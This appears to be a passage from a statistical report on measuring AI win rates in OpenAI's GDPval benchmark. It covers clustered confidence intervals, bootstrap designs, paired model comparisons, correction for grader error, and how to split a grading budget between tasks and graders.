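The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 versions each. Intervals that treated the problems as independent had about the same width in both cases, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99 to 51 percent.

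Resampling whole templates helped, but with 10 templates the intervals contained the true score only 85 percent of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, the intervals contained the true score 53 percent of the time when all the tasks came from two software projects and never when they came from one, because a single project leaves nothing to resample. So a clustered bootstrap is a poor choice for an occupation with five tasks and a doubtful one for a sector with 25.

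Qiu instead estimated the correlation from other data and widened the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. In the sets with few sources, this restored coverage to 93–98 percent for scores based on single attempts.

OpenAI could do the same by estimating ρ from its verdicts on earlier AIs. The correlation may differ between AIs. On SWE-bench, it ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90 percent of systems. Still, results from ten randomly chosen systems predicted the loss of precision for a typical other system to within 3 percent, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects.

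Qiu also shows that grouping doesn't always add uncertainty. The usual intervals were much too narrow when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied from one draw of maths problems to the next, but wide enough when the mix was fixed. GDPval always has five tasks from each of its 44 occupations, so differences between occupations add no uncertainty to a claim about those 44.

Differences between occupations add uncertainty to a claim about office work in general, because OpenAI could have picked other occupations. If verdicts on different tasks in the same occupation had a correlation of 0.05, the overall margin of error would rise from 4.5 to 5.4 points (own arithmetic). Besides the shared type of work, these verdicts could be correlated because the same professional may have written several of the tasks.

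### Resampling tasks, deliverables and verdicts

For all 220 tasks together, a bootstrap can reproduce the whole structure of GDPval:

1. Draw 220 tasks at random from the 220, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each drawn task, draw three of the AI's three deliverables, again with replacement.
3. For each drawn deliverable, draw three of its three verdicts with replacement.
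4. Calculate the win rate, repeat everything 10,000 times, and take the range of the middle 95 percent of the results.

This interval is slightly too wide, with a margin of about 4.9 points compared with 4.5 from the design effect (own arithmetic, with ρ at 0.4 for every pair of verdicts on a task). Task averages already reflect random variation in which deliverables the AI produced and which experts graded them, and steps 2 and 3 count some of that variation again. Resampling only whole tasks, with all nine verdicts attached, gives a margin of about 4.5 points. The extra steps are still useful because evaluators can turn them on and off separately to see how much of the uncertainty comes from each source.

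Patwardhan and colleagues used a different bootstrap for their agreement rates. They kept the tasks and deliverables fixed, resampled the grades of each deliverable, averaged them, and then averaged across deliverables. The same method would give a win rate a margin of only about 1.4 points (own arithmetic, same assumptions). That interval would show how the score might change if similar experts regraded the same 660 deliverables, but not how the AI might do on another 220 tasks, which is what people usually want to know when they cite GDPval as evidence about professional work.

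In the conference version of OpenAI's paper, Patwardhan and colleagues say they report results with confidence intervals, but they don't appear to explain how they calculated the intervals for win rates. Readers therefore can't tell whether the error bars on the win-rate chart include the uncertainty from having only 220 tasks.

Other developers are often no clearer. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* points out that Scale AI's leaderboard reports scores plus or minus an amount labeled only as a "range". Anthropic has described some error bars as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems", without naming the confidence level. If Anthropic resampled only within problems, those error bars also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

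### Comparing two AIs on the same tasks

Because every AI in GDPval attempted the same tasks, a comparison between two of them can be more precise than their separate intervals suggest. If a human deliverable is weak, both AIs will probably beat it, and that shared luck cancels out in the difference. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one AI's score from the other's on each task and calculating the standard error of those differences. If the two AIs' scores vary equally from task to task and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of only a third, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.)

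GPT-5 scored 3.8 points higher than o3. The margin for that difference would be about 6 points if OpenAI had tested the two models on separate tasks. Pairing their results on the same tasks reduces it to about 4.4 points, assuming a correlation of 0.5. Even then, the data would not rule out that o3 is as good as GPT-5. Claude's 8.6-point lead over GPT-5 exceeds the margin either way. I calculated these margins assuming nine verdicts per task and ρ = 0.4.

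Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard paired intervals were also much too narrow for small sets, and they recommended a Bayesian version. Arawjo reports that a Bayesian method for paired yes-or-no results, probably the same one, performs worse beyond about 125 items. It may therefore suit comparisons within one sector better than one across all 220 tasks.

### Intervals around an attenuated rate

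None of these intervals corrects for grader noise pulling win rates toward 50 percent. Suppose an AI's deliverables are better on 30 percent of tasks and graders reverse 17.8 percent of verdicts, as GDPval's agreement rate implies if every verdict is equally likely to be reversed. The AI's expected win rate is then 37 percent. With GDPval's design, a typical 95 percent interval would run from 33 to 41 percent, and only about 11 percent of such intervals would contain the true share of 30 percent (own arithmetic, with ρ at 0.4).

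The same intervals would contain the vote share about 95 percent of the time.

Correcting the win rate shifts its confidence interval and widens it. At a flip rate of 17.8 percent, the attenuation correction divides both the win rate's distance from 50 percent and its random variation by 0.645, so the margin of error grows by a factor of 1.55. The margin for 220 tasks near parity rises from 4.5 to 7.0 points, and the margin for a sector rises from 13 to 21 points.

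For GPT-5, the calculations from GDPval's 2025 results give the following intervals:

| Calculation | Estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported rate | 39 | 35 to 43 |
| Constant flip rate | 33 | 26 to 40 |
| Quality gap, 70.8% agreement at parity | 36 | 31 to 42 |
| Quality gap, 70.8% agreement on average | 34 | 28 to 40 |

(Own arithmetic, in percent, with nine verdicts per task, ρ at 0.4 and grader noise treated as known exactly.)

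The interval around the reported rate excludes two of the three corrected estimates, but all four intervals exclude 50 percent, so GPT-5 was below parity in every calculation. If the flip rate is known, the attenuation correction can't change that conclusion, because it multiplies the interval's width and its distance from 50 percent by the same factor. The correction can still change whether an AI passes a test that allows a set margin from parity.

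The flip rate is also an estimate, and its uncertainty widens the interval further. Suppose the agreement rate of 70.8 percent has a margin of 3 points. Even if GPT-5's win rate were known exactly, its corrected share could then be anywhere from 32 to 34 percent. With this uncertainty included, its total margin would grow only from 6.8 to 6.9 points. The effect is larger for an AI further from parity. GPT-5.2's corrected share could be anywhere from 80 to 85 percent, and its total margin would grow from 6.4 to 6.8 points (own arithmetic, assuming a constant flip rate and no ties).

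Sampling error in the agreement rate is therefore minor compared with two other problems, which are reusing the 2025 rate for later AIs and mistakes that experts share. The intervals in the table don't account for either problem.

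## How many graders and how many tasks a stable estimate needs

An evaluator who can collect 1,000 verdicts could get one on each of 1,000 tasks or five on each of 200. Two studies from 2024 seem to recommend opposite choices.

### Two studies with opposite advice

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied machine translations of 181 English documents. Fifteen systems translated them into German and 13 into Chinese. Professional translators marked the errors, and a formula turned the errors into scores. Three translators marked every system's version of each document, which produced almost 140,000 scores.

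The researchers drew smaller simulated studies from these scores and checked whether a repeat would give the same ranking. A repeat counted as a success only if every significant difference between two systems in the first study pointed the same way in the second. Scoring a set of documents once consistently gave more stable results than scoring half as many twice.

The translators' disagreements largely averaged out over many documents. On single documents, the rankings by two translators had an average correlation (Kendall's tau, maximum 1) of 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. Over all the documents that both scored, the correlation was 0.69 for German and 0.85 for Chinese.

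Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, concluded that even 5 to 10 responses per item are too few for many common measures. They fitted a simulator to seven datasets, including tweets and comments that had each been rated by five people for offensiveness or toxicity. They simulated one AI whose ratings followed the same distribution as people's and another that was slightly worse, and tested how much data it took to tell the two apart. With 1,000 items, comparing average errors required at least 25 raters per item. On a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item could work better than covering more items.

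Riley and colleagues wanted to rank systems correctly, while Homan and colleagues wanted to measure how far each AI's ratings were from average human opinion on each item. A handful of raters can estimate that average only roughly.

Homan and colleagues also tried a measure closer to a win rate, the share of items on which one AI has a smaller error than the other. Here, more items and fewer responses per item worked better, as in the translation study. If one AI's error on an item is 0.10 and the other's is 0.12, raising the first to 0.11 changes that AI's average error but not which AI wins the item.

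Later work by the same group complicates this. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) found that 1,000 responses or fewer could be enough on every dataset for at least one measure, but almost always with more than 10 responses per item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) report that even the count of wins worked best with 100 responses per item on two of three datasets, and with 4 on the third.

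But in those two papers, the win goes to the AI whose spread of answers is closer to that of humans, and a few responses aren't enough to measure a spread. In GDPval, a win is one expert's choice between two deliverables, so a single verdict is enough to count it. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, similarly summarise the group's advice as using more items to match the majority vote and more raters to capture the range of opinion.

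### Rankings settle before scores do

A study can rank AIs correctly and still get every win rate wrong, because grading that is equally noisy for every AI shrinks the gaps between them without changing their order. *JudgmentBench* (2026) also distinguishes rankings from win rates. Adding annotators can bring a pooled ranking closer to the correct order even if each annotator is only modestly accurate, but the win rate still reflects the accuracy of single judgments.

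Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, measured how much data a stable ranking needs. They collected over 120,000 comparisons between seven text-to-speech systems from more than 1,900 native speakers of ten Indian languages, then checked how much of this data was enough to produce nearly the same ranking (a rank correlation of at least 0.95). It took 100 to 200 raters. With 200 raters, it took about 1,000 different sentences to rank five or seven systems and 500 to rank three. At the study's average of 63 comparisons per rater, 100 to 200 raters would make about 6,000 to 13,000 comparisons (own arithmetic).

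The scores were less certain than the ranking. With five systems and 200 raters, the 95 percent confidence intervals averaged 17 points wide on an Elo-like scale, or about 2.5 percentage points of win rate for evenly matched systems (calculated for this report with the standard Elo formula). Even with all the data, the second- and third-place systems, 5 points apart, were statistically tied.

Smaller numbers can be enough for a yes-or-no decision. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether an AI judge can replace human annotators, and recommends at least 100 items with three annotations each. Most AI judges that passed with 300 items also passed with about 100, although the underlying score was still changing. The sample size for a win rate against professionals has to be calculated from the variance of the verdicts, not taken from any of these figures.

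### Splitting the variance

Verdicts vary for three reasons. Some tasks suit the AI better than others, some of the AI's attempts at a task are better than others, and graders disagree about the same attempt. Let T, S and G be the parts of a single verdict's variance that come from the task, the attempt and the grader. With n tasks, s attempts per task and k graders per attempt,

variance of the win rate = T/n + S/(ns) + G/(nsk).

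The uncertainty in a win rate comes from the choice of tasks, the AI's luck on each task, and grader noise. More tasks reduce all three, more attempts per task reduce the last two, and more graders reduce only grader noise. Even with infinitely many graders, the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and the AI's luck would remain.

Suppose T is 20 percent of the total, S is 20 percent and G is 60 percent. These shares reproduce the earlier correlations of 0.4 between verdicts on the same deliverable and 0.2 between verdicts on different attempts. GDPval's 1,980 verdicts per AI could be spread in several ways:

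| Tasks | Attempts per task | Graders per attempt | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 3 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 660 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 660 | 3 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 1,980 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |

(Own arithmetic, for a win rate near 50 percent. The first row is GDPval's design.)

OpenAI already has 1,320 tasks with professional deliverables. Grading one attempt per task, once each, would take a third fewer verdicts than the current design and cut the margin from 3.8 points to 2.7 (own arithmetic, same assumptions).

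The formula assumes that graders' errors are unrelated from one task to the next. This assumption fails if a few people do all the grading, because a grader who dislikes the AI's style will mark it down on every task. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on AI judges, shows that only adding judges, not items, reduces the error from particular judges favouring particular systems. Suppose graders' personal leanings for or against an AI have a standard deviation of 10 points. With five graders, these leanings alone would cause a margin of error of 8.8 points, even with a million tasks. With 220 graders, they would cause a margin of 1.3 points (own arithmetic).

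In one dataset of toxicity ratings, the same people had rated batches of 20 comments. When Pandita and colleagues (2026) kept these batches together in their simulations, the number of ratings needed to tell two AIs apart by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

When graders compare two deliverables directly, differences in how harsh they are mostly cancel out, because a harsh grader will think less of both. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, found that differences in severity between raters accounted for 27 to 33 percent of the variance in ratings. Direct comparison doesn't remove a grader's preference for one side's style.

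Riley and colleagues found a similar benefit when the same translator scored every system's version of a document. This roughly doubled the stability of the German rankings compared with assigning the versions to translators at random. When comparing several AIs on GDPval, it would therefore help to have one expert grade all of the AIs' deliverables for a task.

More tasks, graders and attempts reduce only random variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that researchers can reduce the effect of a choice that stays fixed throughout an evaluation, such as the scoring method, only by averaging results across several alternatives.

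### When new tasks are expensive

Adding a task costs more than adding a grader unless the task and the professional's deliverable already exist. Patwardhan and colleagues report that an expert's first review of a GDPval task took 109 minutes on average and cost $86, while the professional's own work on a task cost $361. Both dollar figures are based on median wages, so they are probably too low for experts with an average of 14 years' experience. They also leave out the cost of writing and checking the tasks.

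With existing tasks, $100,000 pays for 1,162 reviews. If the evaluator also has to pay for the professionals' deliverables, it pays for far fewer:

| Design | Existing tasks | Margin | New tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, one grader | 1,162 | 2.9 | 223 | 6.6 |
| One attempt, three graders | 387 | 3.9 | 161 | 6.0 |
| Three attempts, one grader each | 387 | 3.4 | 161 | 5.3 |

(Own arithmetic, margins in points near a 50 percent win rate, with the same variance shares as before. It ignores the cost of running the AI, which for GPT-5 was less than a dollar per attempt.)

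When tasks are expensive, it is better to collect about three verdicts on each than one. Having each grader judge a different attempt by the AI is better still, because another attempt costs almost nothing and averages out some of the AI's luck. This trade-off did not arise in the translation study, because source documents are cheap and the study counted only the cost of ratings.

### What extra graders do for the bias

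Majority verdicts reduce the pull toward 50 percent, which new tasks leave in place.

With three graders, the majority is wrong if two or all three of them are wrong. If each has a flip rate of e and they err independently, this happens with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³.

At GDPval's estimated flip rate of 17.8 percent, a majority of three errs 8.3 percent of the time and a majority of five 4.2 percent. An AI whose deliverables are better on 33 percent of tasks would then get these scores (own arithmetic, without ties):

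| Graders per task | Majority verdict is wrong | Expected win rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | 39% | $86 |
| 3 | 8.3% | 36% | $258 |
| 5 | 4.2% | 34% | $430 |

Three graders remove about half of the bias and five remove about three quarters. OpenAI could calculate the majority-of-three figure for GPT-5 without further grading, because it already has three verdicts on every deliverable. That figure would estimate task share rather than vote share.

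Adding graders helps less if they share mistakes. Suppose a hidden fault, such as a wrong growth rate, fools every grader on 10 percent of tasks, and independent errors on the other tasks bring the total flip rate to 17.8 percent. The same AI would still score 39 percent with one grader and about 37 percent with either three or five, and adding more graders would never bring its score below 36 percent (own arithmetic). These graders would agree with each other 86 percent of the time. If agreement were 70.8 percent, as in GDPval, and shared mistakes still affected 10 percent of tasks, the total flip rate would be about 28 percent.

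Errors also concentrate on close comparisons, where adding a second and third grader helps least. In the quality-gap calculation for an AI at parity, a single grader errs on about 22 percent of comparisons and a majority vote of three graders errs on about 16 percent. The majority's error rate would be 12 percent if every comparison were equally hard (own arithmetic, with 70.8 percent agreement at parity).

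*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of people's preferences in text and audio, shows the same pattern. For text, the first rater agreed with a panel of 8 to 10 people 61 percent of the time. Agreement was 78 percent in the fifth of cases with the widest gap between the options and 49 percent, no better than chance, in the fifth with the narrowest. The choice settled on the panel's after an average of about three raters, or about two when the gap was wide.

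If the flip rate is known, majority votes are also an inefficient way to remove bias. For an AI near parity and existing tasks, the evaluator would need about 1.8 times as many verdicts to reach the same margin of error with corrected majorities of three as with corrected single verdicts (own arithmetic). But a majority verdict needs less correction, so a wrong estimate of the flip rate distorts the corrected win rate less.

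### How many tasks, and at what price

For a win rate near 50 percent, a margin of 5 points takes

n = ¼ × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 385

tasks with one verdict each. That is enough for the uncorrected rate. Correcting for a known flip rate of 17.8 percent widens the margin by a factor of 1.55, so the evaluator needs 1.55² times as many tasks, or about 925.

A non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin takes more. The AI's whole 95 percent confidence interval must be above 45 percent, so an AI at exactly 45 percent would pass by luck 2.5 percent of the time. The test should also have enough power, meaning a high enough chance that an AI that deserves to pass does pass. For 80 percent power when the AI is exactly at parity,

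n = ¼ × ((1.96 + 0.84)/0.05)² ≈ 785.

Grading errors shrink the 5-point margin to 3.2 points, which raises the number to about 1,890. With $86 per review, the costs are:

| Goal | Graders never err | Corrected for a 17.8% flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error of 5 points | 385 tasks, $33,000 | 925 tasks, $80,000 |
| 5-point non-inferiority test, 80% power | 785 tasks, $68,000 | 1,890 tasks, $163,000 |
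| 5-point non-inferiority test, 90% power | 1,050 tasks, $90,000 | 2,530 tasks, $218,000 |

(Own arithmetic, for one AI at parity, one verdict per task, no ties, independent tasks and a known flip rate. The tasks and professional deliverables already exist.)

If professionals first had to do the 1,890 tasks, the bill would rise from $163,000 to about $845,000.

These numbers depend heavily on how good the AI is. If it is better on 52 percent of tasks, 80 percent power requires only about 960 tasks, because the AI is further from the 45 percent limit. An AI that is better on 48 percent should still pass, but the test would require about 5,240 tasks (own arithmetic, with a flip rate of 17.8 percent).

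GDPval's public set is too small for this test. With nine verdicts on each of the 220 tasks, an AI exactly at parity would pass only about 38 percent of the time. OpenAI could reach 80 percent power with its full set of 1,320 tasks by having the AI attempt each task twice and a different expert grade each attempt. This would cost about $227,000 per AI (own arithmetic, using the variance shares above).

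### A mixed design for $100,000

With a fixed number of verdicts, grading each task once covers the most tasks, but estimating how often graders err requires repeated verdicts on the same task. Grading every task three times provides them but covers only a third as many tasks. A compromise is to grade most tasks once and a random subset three times.

For $100,000, an evaluator with enough existing tasks could collect one verdict on each of 712 tasks and three on each of another 150, for a total of 862 tasks and 1,162 verdicts. The steps are:

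1. Before any grading starts, draw the 150 tasks at random, in proportion to the number of tasks in each occupation.
2. Spread the work over as many graders as possible, without telling them which tasks other people will also grade.
3. Average the three verdicts on each of the 150 tasks, so that every task counts equally, and calculate the win rate p from all 862.
4. Calculate the agreement rate A from the 150 tasks, and from it the shrinking factor √(2A − 1).
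5. Divide the win rate's distance from 50 percent by this factor, and resample whole tasks to get a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both p and A.

Suppose the AI's deliverables are better on 40 percent of tasks and the flip rate is 17.8 percent. The win rate will be around 43.6 percent and the agreement rate around 70.8 percent. The 150 tasks determine the flip rate to within about 4 points, which is enough for a useful correction. For the same $100,000, the alternatives would typically give:

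| Design | Tasks | Estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict each, uncorrected | 1,162 | 43.6 | 41 to 46 |
| Majority of three, uncorrected | 387 | 41.7 | 37 to 47 |
| Three verdicts each, corrected | 387 | 40 | 34 to 46 |
| Mixed design, corrected | 862 | 40 | 35 to 45 |

(Own arithmetic, in percent, with a constant flip rate, independent errors and no ties.)

The first design has the narrowest interval, but it misses the true share of 40 percent. Of the two corrected intervals, the mixed design's is narrower, but only by about a percentage point on each side.

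For this AI, the number of repeated tasks hardly matters, since any number between 50 and 200 gives a margin of 5.0 to 5.3 points. But an AI further from parity needs a larger correction, so errors in the estimated flip rate matter more. If the AI were better on 80 percent of tasks, the margin would be 7.7 points with 50 repeated tasks and 5.6 with 150 (own arithmetic).

Grading 300 tasks twice would cost the same as grading 150 three times and estimate the agreement rate about as precisely. However, three verdicts can split in four ways, from unanimous for the AI to unanimous for the human, while two can only agree or disagree. If graders err independently and all comparisons are equally hard, the frequencies of these four results are enough to estimate separate error rates for the AI's deserved wins and deserved losses. The estimates from 150 tasks would be rough, and a mixture of easy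 and hard comparisons could produce the same frequencies, so they would be more useful as a warning that a single flip rate is wrong than as a replacement for it.

Choosing the repeated tasks after seeing which ones look difficult would make graders look noisier than they are. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested related ways of spending a limited budget on human labels. They recommend starting simply, by grouping the items by an automated judge's score, sampling from each group in proportion to its size and averaging the human labels. On three datasets of human preferences, adding a score-based correction to this method reduced the mean squared error by only 1 to 5 percent in the main tests.

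Liu and colleagues also tried using a first round of labels to decide where to collect more. In a test on 19 question-answering systems, this improved the estimates for 17, but the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94 percent of the time. On the preference data, it helped in one of eight set-ups. For the mixed design, an evaluator could use GDPval's automated grader to group the tasks before drawing the 150, but should fix the size of the subset in advance.

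The design also can't detect mistakes that all three graders share. An evaluator who suspects such mistakes could spend part of the budget on deliverables with planted faults. Fifty of these with one verdict each would cost $4,300, which would mean 50 fewer single-graded tasks and a margin less than 0.2 points wider (own arithmetic).
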